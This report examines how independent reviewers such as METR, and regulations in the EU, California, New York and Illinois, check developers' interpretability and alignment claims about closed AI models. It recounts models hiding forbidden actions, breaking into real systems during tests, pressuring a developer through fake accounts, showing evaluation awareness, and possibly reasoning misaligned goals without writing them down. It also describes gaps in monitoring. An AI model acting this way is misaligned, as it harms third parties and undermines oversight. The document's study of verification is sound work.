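The next day, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed its priorities over the past year. The team had mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially monitoring misalignment that models do not express and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey cites the decline in written reasoning and recent incidents in which models attacked real systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. The team also continues basic research on how models think and generalise. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith, Nanda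 and colleagues, describes that move as a shift towards solving practical problems directly.

### Finding a problem and showing that none exists

The new priorities suit the methods, which have worked best for finding problems. A tool used this way can make many mistakes and still be valuable, because researchers can check its suggestions. If the NLA had been wrong about why Claude switched to Russian, Anthropic would have searched its training data and found nothing. But to show that a model has no problem, researchers need to know how often the tool misses one, just as they do when an audit fails to find one.

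Anthropic looked for signs of deception in Sonnet 4.5 by ranking sparse autoencoder (SAE) features by how much they had changed since an early training checkpoint. Among the features that had changed, the researchers found none related to deception or secrecy, but they acknowledged that this did not rule deception out. The method could have missed a tendency that was already present at the early checkpoint or one that the SAE did not represent.

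NLAs have gaps of their own. On the blackmail scenario, they detected evaluation awareness in fewer transcripts than Claude's written remarks did, apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from replies thousands of tokens long. Suppose that signs of suspicion appear at 1% of the tokens in a reply. The chance that a random sample of 50 includes at least one is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%.

Most such replies would therefore look free of suspicion. Describing every token would solve this, but each description takes about 500 tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the method impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens of transcript. They also warn that a model may hold information it cannot put into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour.

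Anthropic's overall risk rating shows how much its assessments still depend on its models' behaviour. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain how its models would act. METR, an outside evaluation group, also judged the risk to be low in October 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited.

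## Outside reviewers with confidential access

In a confidential review, an outside body sees material that the developer does not publish, then reports its conclusions. This can help people who cannot examine a closed model's activations, but how much depends on what the reviewer did. METR reached its October 2026 verdict by reading Anthropic's own account of its evidence. Reading such an account can expose bad reasoning. Inspecting the raw results can also expose selective reporting, but an error in the measurement itself may show up only when someone reruns the analysis.

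### The October 2026 review

In its misalignment section, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues from eight claims that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. One is that the models are very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not noticed. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training processes, the way it trained these models, and its alignment assessment. Interpretability findings, like those in the Claude system cards, bear mainly on the alignment assessment.

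In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. They had no raw results beyond any examples in the report and ran no tests of their own for the review, so they could not check whether any measurements Anthropic made inside its models were correct.

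The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

METR's agreement on the level of risk therefore does little to support Anthropic's evidence, from behaviour or activations, that its models are aligned. A model too weak to cause a catastrophe would pose a low risk even if all of that evidence were wrong. This reason for low risk will weaken as models become more capable, and developers will need better evidence of alignment than METR found here.

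The internal report contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. From the review, the public knows that the withheld examples are unfavourable, but it cannot judge how unfavourable they are.

### What METR saw in earlier reviews

METR had more information a year earlier, when it reviewed Anthropic's first report of this kind. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report, along with an internal review and METR's review, as practice for obligations it might later have under its own safety policy.

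According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the unredacted report, a draft of its internal review, and sample data from the alignment tests behind the Claude 4 system card. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, asked follow-up questions, and interviewed key employees. One question was about a "deceptive AI persona" that Anthropic had seen in early snapshots of the model. API users could not have investigated that persona because they never had access to those snapshots. METR does not list access to the model's activations among the evidence.

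METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main disagreement was with Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought the model might be able to act on a misaligned goal without writing it down, and could in theory do much "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests would not reveal. METR considered this unlikely, partly because of its experience with earlier models. Evidence from activations would be particularly useful here, because this reasoning would not appear in the text.

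The reviewers had to assume that Anthropic was answering many of their questions in good faith, and their procedures would not have worked against a developer trying to game the review. The exchange did improve the report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 and 3, largely because Anthropic dealt with some of METR's objections.

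For Claude Opus 4.6, METR relied more on written answers. METR's full review (2026) lists its evidence as answers to more than two dozen questions, a draft internal review, and the passages that Anthropic redacted from the public report. METR also drew on its own behavioural tests, including its estimate of how long a task the model could complete. In its March 2026 summary, METR agreed that the risk was very low but doubted that Anthropic's alignment assessment was sensitive enough, because evaluation awareness might have weakened the results and the assessment had missed some mild misbehaviour. METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

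| METR's review | What Anthropic shared | What METR did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | Unredacted report, samples of test data, answers, interviews | Read the account, inspected some raw results, questioned staff |
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers | Read and questioned the account, used its own behavioural tests |
| Misalignment section, October 2026 | Internal risk report only | Read the account |
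| Speed-up of AI research, November 2026 | Private risk report and extensive internal data | Examined internal data |

Raw results are most useful if the reviewer chooses which ones to see. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 1% of its test transcripts. A reviewer who draws 300 at random has a

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

chance of seeing at least one case. If the developer picks the 300, this calculation no longer applies, because the developer may have picked them for being typical or easy to read. The same is true of lists of features and J-lens words.

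A developer may also find its own mistakes while preparing material for a reviewer. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed some transcripts of tests with internet access. Anthropic noticed this in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident among them. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

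### The argument for access to the internals

Casper and colleagues' 2024 paper on black-box audits gives several reasons why outputs alone are not enough, besides the fact that auditors cannot try every input. With the weights, an auditor can calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a harmful answer, which finds failures much more efficiently than trial and error. An auditor who can fine-tune the model may also uncover abilities it does not normally show. An auditor who can only study the model from outside may end up relying on its own explanation of its behaviour, which can be wrong, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it did addition apparently was.

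The best tools in AuditBench used only text, but this does little to weaken the argument, because an auditor with the weights can use those tools too. AuditBench is better evidence about which tools an auditor should try first than about how much access the auditor should have. Minder and colleagues' agents did much better with model diffing than with chat alone, which suggests that access beyond chat can help.

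Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, code, data and the results of internal tests. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports depended mainly on this kind of access. It let METR find weaknesses in monitoring that prompting would not have revealed, but not test a claim about a feature or a steering experiment.

De facto white-box access would let a reviewer run such a test without receiving the weights. For the Claude Sonnet 4.5 experiments on evaluation awareness, the reviewer could write new scenarios, have Anthropic suppress the same 14 directions along with a new set of random ones, and read every reply. Casper and colleagues also suggest protecting the model with secure rooms on the developer's premises and legal penalties for leaks.

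### A dispute that behaviour may not settle

The UK government's AISI had a different role in 2026 because it ran the tests itself and so had the raw results. In August it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had acted against real people and organisations during a cybersecurity exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), this happened in 9 of 43 runs. AISI had given the model internet access and tested it without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models. AISI's report was about the model's behaviour, but the test required more access than an ordinary API customer has.

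XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) recounts how the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations in October. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models tested, but AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were more aware of being evaluated.

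Transcripts may not be enough to decide between these explanations. Repeating the Sonnet 4.5 suppression experiment on the newer models would provide more direct evidence, but AISI would need either Anthropic's help or access to the models' activations.

### Reasons for secrecy and what it costs

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this evidence confidential. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Interpretability results could also be misused. For example, a precise method for suppressing a model's refusals could help anyone who had stolen its weights.

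In the 2025 pilot, METR reviewed Anthropic's redactions as well as its argument. It considered what Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether Anthropic had given enough weight to the public's interest in transparency, and whether any redaction affected METR's disagreements with the report. It found the redactions small, clearly marked and reasonable. The only ones that mattered to its assessment concerned differences between models, including an estimate of the increase in effective computing power used to train Opus 4. METR agreed that these details should be withheld, but persuaded Anthropic to describe in general terms what it had shared.

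Redactions mattered much more in November 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

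Much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. This ambiguity makes the secrecy a bigger problem, because the verdict depends on the reviewer's judgement and readers cannot form their own. They would lose little by relying on a competent reviewer's summary if the evidence were clear. A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders have only part of the evidence they would need to decide who was right.

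In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) had warned in September against relying on such verdicts. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face, thinks developers' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify. She wants reviewers to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust that a reviewer was not lying, but they could judge its scientific reasoning and notice if the reviewer was incompetent or too friendly to the developer. She accepts that full transparency is impossible. The Hugging Face report described METR's methods but did not include its prompts or code.

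Cotra's proposal conflicts with Anthropic's reason for the November redactions. She wants competitors to learn from published evidence so that developers can copy one another's safety methods, while Anthropic wanted to withhold information that would speed competitors up. Both aims are reasonable, and a single document can contain both kinds of information. Much interpretability evidence should be easier to publish than evidence about research speed, since a list of failed steering experiments would do little to help a competitor train a stronger model.

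### Who controls the reviewer

Anthropic chooses its own reviewers. In October 2026 it announced that it was giving a METR team employee-like access and also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Under its independence criteria, evaluators cannot own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR is a nonprofit, but any reviewer of a closed model depends on the developer for access, even if its funding comes from elsewhere.

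Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at will, and the two organisations are too close. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to step aside if applied to it. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but Gyges objects that METR has no comparable authority.

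People also move between the two organisations. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) announced that he would soon join METR. A former employee may be reluctant to criticise old colleagues, but also knows where to look for problems. Benton's essay does criticise Anthropic, arguing that competition pushes it and every other leading AI company to underinvest in safety. Personal ties are therefore more a reason to want published evidence and a second reviewer than to dismiss METR's findings.

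Control over publication may matter more. For the October review of the misalignment section, Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments. The veto could still have done harm without anyone noticing. Suppose that a developer's models are dangerous, and that each of three independent reviewers has a 50% chance of missing this. The chance that at least one gives a favourable verdict is

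1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%.

A developer that could suppress unfavourable verdicts would usually have a favourable one to publish. If all three reviews had to appear, the public would see three favourable verdicts only 12.5% of the time.

The terms have become less restrictive. Companies in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had no right to approve the industry-wide report, although METR cautioned that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the risk analysis by METR's team embedded at the company. The team's six members have company hardware, office space, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. If that access includes tools for analysing activations,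 METR could rerun an interpretability experiment on the original closed model.

METR has published unfavourable findings. In its May 2026 review, it concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. METR published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's revisions, so readers could see what it had objected to. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR greater access. This is some evidence that reviewers do not lose access when they criticise a company. However, METR had not disputed that the overall risk was low in its reviews of Opus 4 and Opus 4.6. A reviewer that found a model too dangerous to release would strain the arrangement much more.

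## What developers disclose and what rules require

Most people judging a claim about a closed model have less information than METR did. They rely on the developer's paper, and the developer chose which prompts, features, layers and steering strengths to report. Selective reporting means making such choices after seeing the results, or leaving failed analyses unpublished, so that a finding looks stronger than it is. It can happen without dishonesty, since a researcher can sincerely blame each failure on a mistake in the set-up. Sceptics could run the missing analyses themselves if the model's weights were open, but only the developer can run them on a closed model.

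### Why the number of attempts matters

Suppose that researchers steer a model with 1,000 features, none of which has anything to do with deception, and that their test for an increase in deception gives a false positive 1% of the time. On average,

1,000 × 0.01 = 10

features will appear to work. If the paper describes only the best three, readers may be very impressed, because three irrelevant features would all pass by chance only once in a million times. That reasoning is sound if the researchers tried three features and worthless if they tried 1,000.

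Now suppose that 20 of the 1,000 features do affect deception, and that the test has an 80% chance of detecting each one. The researchers should expect 16 of these features to pass, along with about 10 irrelevant ones, so about 38% of the features that pass would be irrelevant. Testing all 26 again on new prompts would remove nearly all the irrelevant features and keep about 13 of the real ones. But a second test removes only false positives that arise by chance. If strong steering in any direction makes the model incoherent, and the grader mistakes incoherence for deception, irrelevant features will keep passing. Steering with random features would reveal this problem.

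Other choices have the same effect. Five layers, four strengths and three sets of prompts allow 60 versions of an experiment on a single feature. If the results were independent, an irrelevant feature would pass at least one version with a probability of

1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 45%.

Real results are correlated, so the true figure is lower, but it can still be far above 1%.

Readers can allow for selection when researchers disclose it. Lindsey acknowledged that Claude Opus 4.1's 20% success rate came from the best layer and strength. Wang and colleagues reported steering GPT-4o with 1,000 features before choosing ten. Their toxic persona feature is unlikely to be a chance finding, because steering away from it also reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

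Circuits have the same weakness. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) says in its subtitle that circuit-level evidence "does not survive defensible analytic variation", meaning that different defensible choices in the analysis lead to different evidence. The paper cites a well-known psychology article on how undisclosed flexibility lets researchers present anything as significant.

### What the five main studies released

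| | Claude 3 Sonnet (2024) | GPT-4 (2024) | Claude 3.5 Haiku (2025) | GPT-4o (2025) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | None | SAE training | Library for open-weight models, two months later | Generating the fine-tuning data | Computing the J-lens |
| Prompts | Examples in the paper | Few, as the study mostly used ordinary text | Shown with the graphs | Yes, with graders | Yes |
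| Feature data | Example texts | Example texts | Interactive graphs | Ranks and example texts for the main features | Word lists for selected prompts |
| Success rates | Few | Scores for whole dictionaries | Graphs gave insight on about a quarter of prompts | Misalignment and incoherence scores | Rates for most swap experiments |
| Negative results | Some prompts with no interesting steps | Many features hard to interpret | Examples the graphs could not explain | No single feature reproduced the full pattern | Failed swaps; unreadable word lists |
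| Model details | Middle layer; size withheld | Layer as a fraction of depth; size withheld | Size withheld | Middle layer; size withheld | Layers as fractions of depth; size withheld |
| Tools for open models | None | SAEs for GPT-2 small | Library and website | None, but the data code works with any model | Code and website |

The later releases are more useful than the first, mainly for studying other models. For example, Ustaomeroglu and Qu used OpenAI's 44 prompts on Llama, and Hanna and colleagues used their library to repeat the Dallas experiment on Gemma. None of the five releases includes enough of the closed model's activations to train a second dictionary and see whether the same features reappear.

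The success rates also measure different things. The one-quarter success rate for Claude 3.5 Haiku covers the prompts the researchers tried, so it includes failures that the paper doesn't describe individually. The 70% success rate for two-step swaps on Sonnet 4.5 covers a set of 50 questions, and readers don't know whether the researchers tried other sets first. The negative results are informative, but the developers also chose which ones to report, and readers can't work out a failure rate from a few examples.

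### Proposed reporting standards

Under a basic checklist, researchers would report how many prompts, features, layers and strengths they tried, how they chose among them, and what the rest showed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) proposes a fuller protocol, in which researchers would report how much of a behaviour their components account for and how much of the activations those components leave unexplained. They would then analyse the inputs where the explanation does poorly, which selective reporting tends to hide.

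The protocol also includes a measure of stability. Researchers apply a method K times with different random seeds, compare every pair of results and take the average:

stability = (1 / (K(K − 1))) × the sum of Align(F_i, F_j) over all i ≠ j.

F_i is the set of features or circuits from seed i, and Align measures how similar two sets are. If three runs have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the stability is 0.7. A developer that published only the two most similar runs could report 0.9.

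In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), Méloux and colleagues treat a circuit as an estimate that varies between runs, as a poll result varies between samples. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), they found that one automatic method could produce substantially different circuits even from the same data. They warn that relying on a single unstable estimate can create unjustified confidence in a model's safety.

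*Certified Circuits* presents a method for finding more stable circuits. It runs 1,000 random deletions and includes a component only if its estimated probability of belonging to the circuit exceeds a threshold. Otherwise it makes no decision. In 40 runs on 100 categories of images, the average overlap between two circuits was 0.973, where overlap is the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. By this measure, two circuits of 100 components with 90 in common would score only 90/110 ≈ 0.82. The result concerns image recognition, and the method achieves stability partly by leaving out doubtful components. A stable circuit can also be wrong in the same way every time, so repeating the analysis with different seeds doesn't replace tests on the original model or comparisons with baselines such as random features.

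Researchers can retrain an SAE with a new seed using fairly little compute, but they can't do the same with a commercial language model. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) acknowledges that most models come without alternative seeds or checkpoints, and names Pythia and OLMo 2 as families that give researchers some options. It also notes that the available models are not a representative sample of possible models, because companies and researchers built them for their own purposes. So a feature that appears in every seed of an SAE for Claude may still be peculiar to that one training run of Claude.

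Preregistration means recording a hypothesis and the planned analysis before collecting the data. It suits the later stages of interpretability research better than the first. Nobody could have preregistered the toxic persona, because OpenAI discovered it by reading the texts that activated the features. After labeling the feature, the researchers could have recorded which jailbreaks they expected to activate it most. A developer can keep such a plan private and still prove its date by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the document. If anyone edits the document, the code no longer matches.

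A hash doesn't stop a developer from registering twenty plans and publishing only the three that succeed. To make hiding failures harder, a third party could hold every plan along with the raw results, including each feature tried and each reply. It would publish the number of experiments, even if their contents stayed confidential, and could inspect a random sample. A developer could still hide failures by running trial experiments before depositing anything.

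Peer review gives researchers a reason to add missing baselines and counts, but reviewers can only ask about failures they suspect. *Explanation Multiplicity* cites a 2026 call by Lan and colleagues for interpretability guidelines that researchers would develop through continuous, collaborative reviewing. This has an advantage over a fixed checklist because the field's tools change every year, and a checklist written for SAEs in 2024 would have had no questions specific to the J-lens.

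### What developers have reason to withhold

In an August 2026 *Science* editorial, *Who checks what AI can do?*, Thorsten Holz writes that the most important findings about frontier AI are also the hardest to verify, because much of the evidence stays inside the companies that produce it. His example is the disclosure by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. He credits the companies for reporting this, but says outsiders had no way to discover, reproduce or verify what had happened. Interpretability results may be even harder to check, because a failed steering experiment leaves no traces outside the developer, whereas an intrusion can leave some on the victim's computers.

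Some secrecy has a clear technical justification. A model uses a fixed matrix to turn its final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. If the activation has d numbers, every full list of scores lies in the same space of at most d dimensions, however large the vocabulary is. Someone who collects enough full lists can estimate d, a detail of model size that developers treat as a commercial secret. Activations from many layers would reveal more. Prompts from a safety test, if published, may end up in the training data of later models and spoil the test.

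These reasons barely apply to the figures that readers need to judge how selectively a developer reported its results, such as the number of features tried or the share of failed swaps. A developer might still prefer not to publish these figures because they make its methods look weaker. If the prompts are sensitive, the developer could deposit them confidentially, which would preserve a record without making them public.

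### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published on 10 July 2025, is the only one of the three main sets of rules that mentions activations. Developers can voluntarily use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting give OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

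Developers that sign the chapter must have independent outside evaluators test such a model. They are exempt if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing model that meets the Code's conditions. They are also exempt if they look early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and fail to appoint any. Independent evaluators must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or in their management.

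Under the Code, internal and external evaluation teams must have adequate access to the model, including activations, gradients and token scores "as appropriate", as well as the version with the fewest safeguards. The suggested minimum for most evaluations is 20 business days. These provisions support a request to rerun a steering experiment, but a developer could cite "as appropriate" to argue that a particular evaluation doesn't need activations. Developers should also weigh the security risks of deeper access.

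Once a model is released, a separate rule requires its developer to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The rule does not mention activations, and developers can meet it through an API. Developers generally cannot delay or block publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days, but may do so in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

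The AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, receives much more information than the public does. Developers must send it all evaluation results relevant to the main risks, descriptions of their methods, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If a model misbehaves in 10% of transcripts, five random samples have only a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of including an example, though the Office can ask for more.

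The samples don't have to include feature activations or word lists from a lens, and the Code doesn't require developers to use interpretability. A developer that uses an analysis of a model's internals to evaluate a major risk would have to report the results, though the Code's examples of evaluation methods don't include interpretability.

Some of the Code's language comes close to the reporting standards above. The Code requires evaluations to be rigorous and reproducible. Developers may show this by measuring statistical significance and power (the chance that a test detects a real effect), repeating evaluations under different conditions, or securely giving the AI Office their data and code. Peer review and independent reproduction also count. These are examples, and developers can choose other methods. No rule explicitly requires developers to report how many features or layers they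 tried.

The AI Office must receive the report without redactions, except those that national security law requires. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Detecting selective reporting therefore depends largely on the Office's staff. The experts who led the drafting wanted the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

### State laws in the US

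California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires them to publish a safety framework that describes their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though they could comply by reporting that none did.

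SB 53 has no provision on activations, feature data or failed analyses. A system card can serve as the required report, and the developer can choose whether to include internal evidence in it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that these reports go to the public, whereas the EU's AI Act requires similar disclosures directly to regulators. The public receives less evidence under California's approach than regulators do under the EU's.

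New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says that New York and California require identical frameworks and reports. The wording differs slightly, since the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to describe their practices "in detail". More importantly, the act lets a new state office consider additional reporting requirements, so New York might be able to ask for the number of analyses behind a safety claim without passing another law.

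| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Published 10 July 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Outside evaluation of models | Required of signatories, with two exceptions | Not required; developers report its extent | Not required; developers report its extent |
| Evaluators' access to activations | "As appropriate" | No provision | No provision |
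| Detailed results | To the AI Office | No general duty | No general duty |
| Public information | Summary, where necessary | Summaries of assessments and results | Summaries of assessments and results |
| Redactions | None for the AI Office, except under national security law | Allowed for trade secrets and security, with reasons | Allowed for trade secrets and security, with reasons |

Both state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This rule might apply to a developer that cited an internal finding as evidence of low risk but hid that most similar tests had failed. However, it exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances, which could protect researchers who sincerely thought the failed tests were faulty. Investigators would also have to learn that those tests existed. Developers must keep unredacted copies of redacted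 passages for five years, but this duty does not cover results they never wrote up.

New York can fine developers up to $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act and up to $3 million for later ones. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced an enforcement team on 17 November.

California and New York both considered stronger checks. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a version of SB 53 that would have required annual third-party audits from 2030. Earlier drafts of New York's RAISE Act also included an audit, but the final law does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard*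 (2025) that without strong verification, SB 53 may catch only fairly egregious violations. It cites the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which used the tobacco industry as an example of how companies can distort public understanding even when evidence is available.

Illinois went further on 6 July 2026, when it enacted what Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement follows a year later. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), auditors will have access to all necessary materials but must respect the developer's security and confidentiality rules. The audits check compliance, so an auditor could confirm that a developer had carried out the interpretability tests it promised without checking whether a feature labelled "deception"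 is related to deception.
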